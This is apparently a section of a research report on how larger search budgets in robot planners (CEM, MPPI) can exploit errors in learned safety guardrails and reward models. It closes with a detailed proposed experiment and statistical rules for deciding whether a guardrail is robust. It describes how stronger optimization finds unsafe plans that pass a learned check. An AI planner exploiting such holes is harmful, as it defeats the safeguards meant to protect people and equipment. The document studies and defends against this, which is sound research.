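Violations that fall and then level off as the search budget grows suggest that the planner's main problem was too little search. If they level off above zero, the guardrail may be missing a constant share of unsafe plans whose task scores are no better than those of safe ones, as in the "same scores" column. A better guardrail would then reduce the remaining violations, but more search would not. Some of these violations may instead come from hazards beyond the planning horizon, which a run with true dynamics and true hazard costs would reveal.

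A curve that falls and then rises is the usual sign of overoptimization, as long as the run with true costs does not also rise. The lowest point gives the best single budget for that planner, model and set of tasks, not a general safe limit. On Wall, success peaked after 11 iterations with the released model, but after fine-tuning on corrected labels, a 30-iteration plan did much better than that peak. Even with one model, different problems reach their lowest point at different iterations, so the average curve does not show where each one turns.

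The curve may also stay flat and then jump, which would suggest a rare hole in the guardrail, meaning a small set of unsafe plans that pass it and beat every safe plan. If one sampled plan in 10,000 lies in the hole, a planner finds it with a probability of 1% at 100 samples, 10% at 1,000 and 63% at 10,000. With the search budget on a logarithmic axis, this looks like a sudden failure. Under CEM, a single run can jump within a few iterations, because one such plan among the elites pulls the next batch toward the hole. The average over many runs would still rise smoothly, so the jumps would be visible only in plots of individual runs.

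If violations rise steadily from the smallest budget, the plans the guardrail misjudges already have above-average task scores among ordinary plans. No larger search budget is then better than the smallest, and the guardrail or its training data needs to be fixed. A steady rise in total violations is stronger evidence of this than a steady rise in undetected ones, because undetected violations can also rise when the planner finds more plans that pass the guardrail.

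### Reading predicted and true cost together

The curve of true violations may be flat because the guardrail withstands the search or because the search has stopped finding anything new. The predicted cost shows which is more likely. If it is still falling while true violations stay flat, the guardrail has withstood some additional selection. If both are flat, the planner has probably converged, and the extra iterations did not test the guardrail further. The predicted cost is not enough alone because it falls in both successful and overoptimized searches.

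The gap between the observed and predicted violation rates shows how much of the predicted improvement is real. Suppose the model assigns a 1% chance of being unsafe to every plan that passes the guardrail, which is correct on average for sampled plans. At 9,000 samples in the first case, the observed rate is 24%, which is 23 percentage points above the prediction. If the gap stays near zero while violations rise, either the model is correctly predicting hazards that the planner accepts, or the hazards lie beyond the end of the plan.

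A growing gap is not always harmful. Choosing the best of many noisy predictions produces one even when the true outcome keeps improving, as with the independent errors in the section on reward models. Whether more search will help depends on the slope. Bakshi and Bose prove that when MPPI weights plans by $e^{\eta\hat J}$, the average true return $J$ changes with $\eta$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb E[J]=\operatorname{Cov}(J,\hat J),$$

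where both the average and the covariance use the planner's current weights. The true return therefore peaks where the scorer stops ranking the planner's current favourites correctly, however well it ranks other plans.

The same identity holds for violations. If a fraction $P$ of the weighted plans is unsafe, then

$$\frac{dP}{d\eta}=P(1-P)\,\big(\bar J_{\text{unsafe}}-\bar J_{\text{safe}}\big),$$

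where the two averages are predicted returns. Violations rise exactly when the unsafe plans among the current candidates have better predictions than the safe ones. An experimenter with a simulator can check this by executing one batch of candidates, before making the search any harder.

The drawer experiments show that the true gain from selection can differ from the predicted gain. All three planners chose plans that their own scorers rated highly. Bakshi and Bose measured a total true gain over an episode of 632 points with the perfect scorer, −151 with the scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels and −373 with the one trained on human labels.

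### What a flat curve leaves open

If a planner draws one batch of plans and picks the best, a low violation rate at $N$ samples limits the rate at a larger budget $N'$. Raising the budget from $N$ to $N'$ multiplies any particular plan's chance of being selected by at most $N'/N$, so the violation rate can grow by at most that factor. If tests establish a rate below 1% at 300 samples, the rate is below 3% at 900 and below 30% at 9,000. Above 30,000 samples, the bound exceeds 100%, so the tests no longer limit the rate.

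Iterations weaken this assurance much faster. An ideal round that keeps the top tenth can multiply the rate by up to ten, so a rate of 1% could reach 100% two rounds later. Gaussian refitting removes this limit, because a plan that was almost impossible in one round can become common under the refitted Gaussian in the next.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which selection harms the goal only once it is stricter than about one in four million. The goal and the error both follow power laws, and the error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of the goal's. A best-of-n experiment with a million samples would miss the harm, but seven ideal rounds that each keep the top tenth would cause it, because together they keep only one in ten million.

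A guardrail may also pass a test on states from gentle search, but a larger search budget can lead the planner to different states. Bakshi and Bose found that, in nearly all the settings where harder search lowered the return, the scorer ranked plans less accurately in the states that hard search reached than in those the cloned policy visited.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance for general-purpose AI, because developers can't write down the true goal and so can't know how the errors are distributed. The paper therefore calls for a limit on optimization. A collision guardrail is an easier case because a simulator records every collision, so tests can reveal a turning point within the range they cover. The paper's argument still applies beyond that range and to any hazard the simulator leaves out. This supports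 capping the deployed planner at the tested budget, counted in iterations as well as samples.

### The earlier cases on one axis

The next table matches the earlier experiments to these shapes. For CEM, the pressure is the ideal figure without refitting. The DINO-WM and LeWM rows cover the 30-iteration searches in which Tian and colleagues executed every iteration's plan. Most of the experiments measured reward or task success, so a rise in either corresponds to a fall in violations, and vice versa.

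| Experiment | Pressure tested (nats) | True outcome as search grew |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n against a reward model | 0 to 10 | Improved, then worsened |
| MPPI, HalfCheetah | 0 to 5.5 | Improved, then worsened |
| MPPI, Hopper | 0 to 5.5 | Improved, then worsened |
| MPPI, drawer and plate-slide, 500 labels | 0 to 5.5 | Worsened from the start |
| MPPI, drawer, human labels | 0 to 5.5 | Flat, then collapsed |
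| MPPI, window-open | 0 to 5.5 | Improved |
| CEM with DINO-WM, Wall | 2.3 to 69 | Improved, then worsened |
| CEM with LeWM, Cube and TwoRoom | 2.3 to 69 | Improved, then worsened slightly |
| CEM with JEPA-WM, Push-T | 10 and 102 | Improved |
| Robot actions chosen by V-GPS | 0 to 3.2 | Improved, then worsened |
| Robot actions chosen by DIVER | 0 to 2.5 | Improved |
| CEM and MPPI with a learned barrier | 12.5 at both budgets | No clear change in violations |

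The turning points occur at different pressures. HalfCheetah's return peaked at about 1.4 nats, while success on Wall peaked at the 11th iteration, which corresponds to 25 ideal nats. The peak depends on the model's accuracy, the task and the starting distribution, so a number of nats that was safe in one system can't be assumed safe in another.

The Hopper row describes only the shape of the curve, because return also fell with the perfect scorer. The drawer task with human labels comes closest to a flat curve followed by a sudden failure. The Push-T row uses two widely separated budgets and an intermediate one with no matching figure in nats, so there could be a small peak between them.

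Only the last row counts constraint violations under a learned guardrail. Both of Younger's budgets applied the same 12.5 nats of pressure, because the planners kept an eighth of the samples in each of six rounds, so the experiment measured the same point on the pressure axis twice. The safety filters with uncertainty margins have no row because their tests never varied the search budget with the filter in place.

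## An experiment that varies search budget and counts violations

No published study appears to have counted true violations of a learned guardrail over a wide range of search budgets. Younger came closest, but used only two sample counts and a fixed number of rounds. The other parts of the method appear in separate studies. Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every iteration, Zhang and Li executed whole batches of candidates, and Bakshi and Bose combined learned and true dynamics with learned and true scorers. A laboratory could combine these parts and apply them to a safety cost.

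### The model, the guardrail and the starts

Younger's public code for PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 is a good base for this experiment because the simulator records every contact and the world model is small, with a latent of 32 numbers. Planning with six rounds of 65,536 sequences takes about 0.7 s on a slice of one A100 GPU. At that speed, one 30-round plan from each of 3,000 starts would take about three hours.

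Younger trained the encoder, the predictor and the barrier network together. For this experiment, the laboratory should freeze the trained encoder and predictor and retrain only the guardrail, so that every guardrail works with the same latents and predictions.

The laboratory should also test a system that plans from camera images. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang et al., 2025) provides code, data and checkpoints for JEPA-WM. Its planning cost compares only the last predicted latent with the goal, but the paper notes that the cost could use all the intermediate predictions, which a guardrail must do. In PointMaze, the laboratory can declare a patch of floor forbidden without changing the images, so the released model needs no retraining. The model predicts one latent per five actions, so the ball could cross the patch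 between two predictions. The guardrail should therefore take two successive latents and the actions between them, and learn from labels that record whether the ball touched the patch at any of the five steps.

Each starting state needs a hazard that the shortest plan could hit and a safe way to make progress. Planning with the true dynamics and true hazard costs can confirm that a safe plan exists. Without a guardrail, the planner should hit the hazard from a large share of the starting states, because a guardrail makes little difference where the best route is already safe. None of the starting states should come from the data used for training or tuning.

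Every plan has to start from exactly the same simulator state. Zhang and Li checked this by restoring each logged start and executing the logged plan again. The outcomes matched in every episode on PointMaze, Push-T and Wall. MetaWorld episodes differed slightly between runs, so they scored and executed all of an episode's candidates within a single run. They also found that the Wall simulator returns an undefined position when the agent moves straight up or down into the border. The laboratory should decide beforehand how to count such outcomes, since dropping them could hide violations.

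### Which budgets to test

The sweep changes one setting at a time, in steps of about a factor of three.

| Setting | Range | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Samples $N$ | 30 to 100,000 | $H=10$, with $K=1$ and $K=30$ |
| Iterations $K$ | 1 to 300 | $N=300$, $H=10$ |
| Horizon $H$ | 3 to 50 steps | $K=30$, with $N=300$ and $N=3{,}000$ |

The horizon covers only about one order of magnitude because a long plan soon exceeds the rollout lengths the predictor trained on.

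For CEM with 30 iterations, each value of $N$ needs two runs, one that keeps 10 elites and one that keeps the top tenth. As $N$ grows from 30 to 100,000 samples, the ideal selection pressure per iteration rises from 1.1 to 9.2 nats with 10 elites but stays at 2.3 nats with the top tenth. If violations rise only in the runs with 10 elites, stronger selection is the likely cause. The single-iteration runs should execute the lowest-cost sample, which makes them a best-of-$N$ test.

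MPPI has no elites, so its runs also need a temperature sweep. For both planners, the laboratory should log the mean and standard deviation of the sampling distribution after every iteration to see whether the search is still changing. Younger's planners keep the variance above a minimum, so the search never stops completely.

A single search of 300 iterations gives the whole curve for $K$ if the simulator executes the current plan after each iteration. The planner should execute the mean plan if it passes the guardrail, and otherwise the lowest-cost sample that passes. If nothing passes, the robot brakes.

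### What to record

The log should contain the predicted and true task cost of every executed plan, its highest predicted and true guardrail cost at any step, whether the task succeeded, and the time of the first contact. A violation should count as undetected if the plan that caused it passed the guardrail at every predicted step, even if an earlier plan failed it.

The laboratory should report undetected violations both per start and per passing plan. Suppose that, at every budget, 1% of the executed plans that pass the guardrail hit a hazard. If a small search finds a passing plan from 10% of the starts and a large search finds one from all of them, the rate of undetected violations per start rises from 0.1% to 1%. The larger search puts the robot in more danger, even though the guardrail is just as reliable on the selected plans.

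The runs with replanning use the same starts and search settings. The robot executes the first action, or the first block of actions, then plans again, repeating this until it reaches the goal, touches a hazard or runs out of time. The episode ends at the first contact so that a run that touches a hazard and then reaches the goal is not counted as a success. About two thirds of the violations in Younger's experiments came in the first 300 of 1,000 steps, so a 300-step limit would record most of them with less than a third of the computation.

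Half of the replanning runs should start each search from the previous plan and half from the original distribution. Comparing the two halves shows whether optimization pressure builds up over an episode. Wang and colleagues recommend that planning evaluations also report the replanning frequency, the time available for planning, the safety margin at execution, and what the system does when no candidate meets the constraint.

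### Learned and true parts in four combinations

The main controls replace the learned dynamics, the learned guardrail cost, or both with the simulator's own.

| | Learned guardrail cost | True guardrail cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned dynamics** | All errors, as in deployment | Predictor error |
| **True dynamics** | Encoder and cost-function errors | No model error |

If the planner uses the true dynamics and true costs in a deterministic simulator, it checks exactly what will happen, so a single plan cannot contain an undetected violation. Any undetected violation points to a software fault. With replanning, this control condition measures how often the robot reaches a state it can't safely leave because the hazard was beyond the planning horizon.

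Suppose the deployed combination of learned predictor and learned guardrail cost has undetected violations from 40 of 3,000 starts. Replacing the predictor with the true dynamics lowers the number to 25, replacing the guardrail cost with the true one lowers it to 10, and replacing both lowers it to zero. The learned predictor adds 15 violations under the learned guardrail and 10 under the true one. The difference of 5 is the interaction, the part that arises only when both components are wrong.

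The order of repairs can matter a lot. On HalfCheetah, giving Bakshi and Bose's planner the true dynamics barely helped until it also had the true scorer, so an engineer who fixed the dynamics first would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

Learned dynamics with a true guardrail cost is the hardest combination to build, because the simulator computes the hazard cost from positions and the predictor outputs latents. The laboratory can train a readout network that converts latents into the robot's movement, add this movement to the known starting position, and check the result against the true hazard map. JEPA-Shield uses a similar readout to check parking plans. The readout also makes errors, so a further run should apply it to latents of real observations. Violations in that run come from the encoder or the readout, since that run doesn't use the predictor.

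Planning with the true dynamics also takes a lot of compute. A plan with 300 samples, 30 iterations and 10 steps needs 90,000 simulator steps, or 270 million for 3,000 starts. These controls may have to be limited to a few hundred starts and the smaller budgets, which would make them useful for finding common errors but not rare ones.

A check that takes less work can sort the deployed combination's violations by cause. After each violation, the laboratory encodes the observations the robot actually received and scores them with the learned guardrail. If the score now indicates contact, the error came from the predictor. If it still indicates safety, either the encoding omitted the hazard or the cost function scored it incorrectly. This check covers only the plans the deployed planner found, whereas the four-way comparison runs a separate search for each combination.

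### Variants of the guardrail

Running every variant at every budget would take too long, so the laboratory can change one feature at a time and test each variant at small, medium and large budgets.

The experiment should first vary the guardrail's training data. Younger's PointGoal1 dataset has 2,022 recorded episodes, enough to train guardrails on 20, 200 and 2,000 of them. Another guardrail should learn from the same number of labels, but with half of them on plans that the planner produced, since such labels helped Bakshi and Bose's drawer planner. If more recorded data improves held-out accuracy but not the violation curve, the guardrail is probably missing examples that only the search reaches.

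Each version needs several training runs, because testing one guardrail on thousands of starts mostly measures that network and gives little evidence about whether the next training run would produce another good one. If five trained guardrails all pass, up to 45% of training runs could still produce bad ones, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 guardrails, all passing.

The laboratory should compare penalties with hard constraints using the same guardrail network and the same limit for calling a plan safe. Penalty weights would range from 0.1, where the planner would often accept a predicted violation to do better on the task, to 1,000, where it almost never would. Contacts that the model predicted count as warned violations. A larger weight should remove these but have little effect on undetected ones.

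For the uncertainty margin, the laboratory can use Younger's five values from 0 to 0.5 m. It should add one margin calibrated on recorded plans and one recalibrated at each budget on the plans the planner selects. If the margin fails because of selection, the one calibrated on recorded plans should let through more violations as $N$ grows. The recalibrated one should limit that increase but cause more braking.

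### How many starts the experiment needs

If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent starts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Tian and colleagues used 148 problems on Wall. With that many, a guardrail with a 2% violation rate would produce no violations 5.03% of the time, so a run without violations just fails to rule out a 2% rate at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000 problems without a violation.

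The starts have to be independent. Each planner in Younger's main data ran 720 episodes, but these reused the same 30 random seeds for every model and safety margin. If one hazard layout causes a guardrail error, the error can recur in many of those episodes. An experiment with 3,000 starts needs 3,000 different layouts, or a wider confidence interval that accounts for the repeats.

Requiring zero violations also rejects many good guardrails. The next table covers rules that allow a few violations. It gives the number of starts needed to exclude a violation rate of 0.1%, and how often a guardrail with a true rate of 0.02% would pass.

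| Violations tolerated | Starts needed | Chance that the better guardrail passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |
| 3 | 7,760 | 93% |

Detecting a change in the violation rate between budgets can take as many episodes as bounding a rate. If the rise from 11 to 20 undetected violations in Younger's experiments reflected the true rates, an unpaired comparison would need about 4,300 episodes at each budget for an 80% chance of detecting it.

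Running both budgets from the same starts makes the comparison more sensitive. The paired test uses only the starts where exactly one budget leads to a violation. Suppose the small search has violations from 12 starts and the large search from 27, with 8 starts in common. Then 4 starts have violations only with the small search, and 19 only with the large one. If the budgets were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. A test that treats the two sets of runs as independent gives 2.4%.

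Both budgets should also use the same random numbers in the planner. In the single-iteration runs, the small search can use the first 300 of the large search's 3,000 plans, so that any difference comes from the additional plans and not from a luckier draw. Under replanning, only the first plan of an episode starts from the same state at both budgets, so the runs are paired by whole episode.

### Fixing the analysis and the decision rule in advance

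An experiment with this many curves will produce some turning points by chance. The laboratory should therefore publish the main comparison, the fitted formula and the decision rule before it runs the final starts. For a violation rate $P$, a suitable formula is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=a+b\,x+c\,x^2,\qquad x=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

which keeps $P$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is positive and $b$ negative, violations fall until $x=-b/2c$ and then rise. If $c$ is zero, the log odds change in a straight line, as in the MPPI example with normally distributed scores. The laboratory can fit the formula without the largest budget and then test its prediction there, much as Gao and colleagues did with best-of-n. With fewer than about ten violations in total, a handful of starts would determine the shape, and upper limits on the rates would be more informative than a fitted curve.

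For one planner and one horizon, a rule for calling a guardrail robust up to a stated number of iterations could read as follows:

1. Test the budgets in increasing order on 7,760 new starts, without replanning. A budget passes with at most 3 undetected violations and fails with 14 or more. Any number in between leaves it undecided.
2. Test each budget with replanning on 775 new starts. It passes if at most 3 episodes contain an undetected violation.
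3. At each budget, the planner must complete the task at least 80% as often as it does with the true guardrail cost and the same learned dynamics.
4. A larger budget extends the claim only if the logged distributions show more optimization pressure than at the previous one.
5. The guardrail is robust up to the last budget before the first one that does not meet all these conditions.

The first condition excludes a rate above 0.1% per start, and the second excludes a rate above 1% per episode. The episodes need their own limit because an independent 0.1% risk on each of 300 plans would give a 26% risk per episode. The third condition keeps a guardrail from passing by making the robot brake everywhere. Its 80% figure is a judgement about usefulness, and a designer could choose a different one.

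Suppose the planner has 0, 1, 1, 3 and 9 undetected violations after 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 iterations and meets the other conditions. The guardrail is then robust up to 100 iterations, and the result at 300 is undecided. The laboratory could run more starts at 300, but it should decide how many beforehand, because adding starts until the guardrail passes would make a false pass more likely.

Testing several budgets does not require a stricter threshold for each. A false claim of robustness has to include the smallest budget at which the true rate is above the limit, and the guardrail passes there at most 5% of the time, however many budgets are tested. Testing more budgets does make a good guardrail more likely to fail at least one of them. Under the first condition, a guardrail with a true rate of 0.02% at each of five budgets would pass all five at least 64% of the time.

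The claim applies only to the budgets tested. Violations could rise briefly between 100 and 300 iterations, but the plans executed after the intermediate iterations should show any such rise.

Even with the 300-step limit, the 775 replanning episodes would take about 45 hours on Younger's hardware at six rounds of 65,536 sequences per step. Using 512 sequences per round would cut that to about two hours.

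### Objections to the proposal

A simulator records only the hazards its designers put in. Wang and colleagues give the example of a cost that covers collisions but omits excessive force, spills, dropped objects and unsafe movement near people. Passing the test therefore shows only that a guardrail works for the recorded hazards. The laboratory can study omissions by creating them deliberately. For example, it can train the guardrail on PointGoal2's hazard zones but not its vases, while the simulator still counts contact with both. A larger search budget should increase vase contacts if the best routes run close to vases. Otherwise, the contact rate may stay flat even though the guardrail wasn't trained on vases.

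Deployed planners often stop early, and a robot that runs ten iterations will not reach the decline found at thirty as long as its budget stays at ten. But budgets can grow without anyone reconsidering the guardrail. In Younger's timing tests, going from 512 to 32,768 sequences per round, a 64-fold increase, lengthened planning only from 0.03 to 0.33 s per step. A faster processor or a longer planning interval could therefore allow many times more search. With a tested limit, the operator would know when a hardware upgrade calls for a new safety test.

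Replanning may correct a wrong prediction before the robot reaches the hazard, so single-plan tests could make a guardrail look worse than it is. The rule therefore includes both single-plan and replanning runs. But as Wang and colleagues point out, replanning gives no protection when sensing, planning and acting take longer than the time left to intervene. Most simulators pause while the planner works, so a larger search doesn't delay the robot's response in simulated time. A robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 3 cm during a 0.03 s search and 33 cm during a 0.33 s search. At least one set of runs should keep the simulated world moving during planning, so that the violation count includes those caused by slower searches.

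The results may not carry over to larger systems. PointGoal's robot has two controls, and Younger notes that such a small search space favours sampling planners. A robot with more joints has more possible plans, including more unusual ones that its model might misjudge, but a larger model trained on more data may make smaller errors. Terver and colleagues compared encoders of several sizes and predictors with 3 to 12 layers. A laboratory could repeat the sweep across a similar range of model sizes to see whether the turning point moves in a consistent direction.

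The experiment could also test whether results from the smaller tasks predict the curve of violations against search budget for a robot arm. If they didn't, each new system would need its own sweep of search budgets. On real hardware, nobody can restore exactly the same state thousands of times. A few hundred runs are more realistic, and 300 runs without a violation would exclude only violation rates above 1%.
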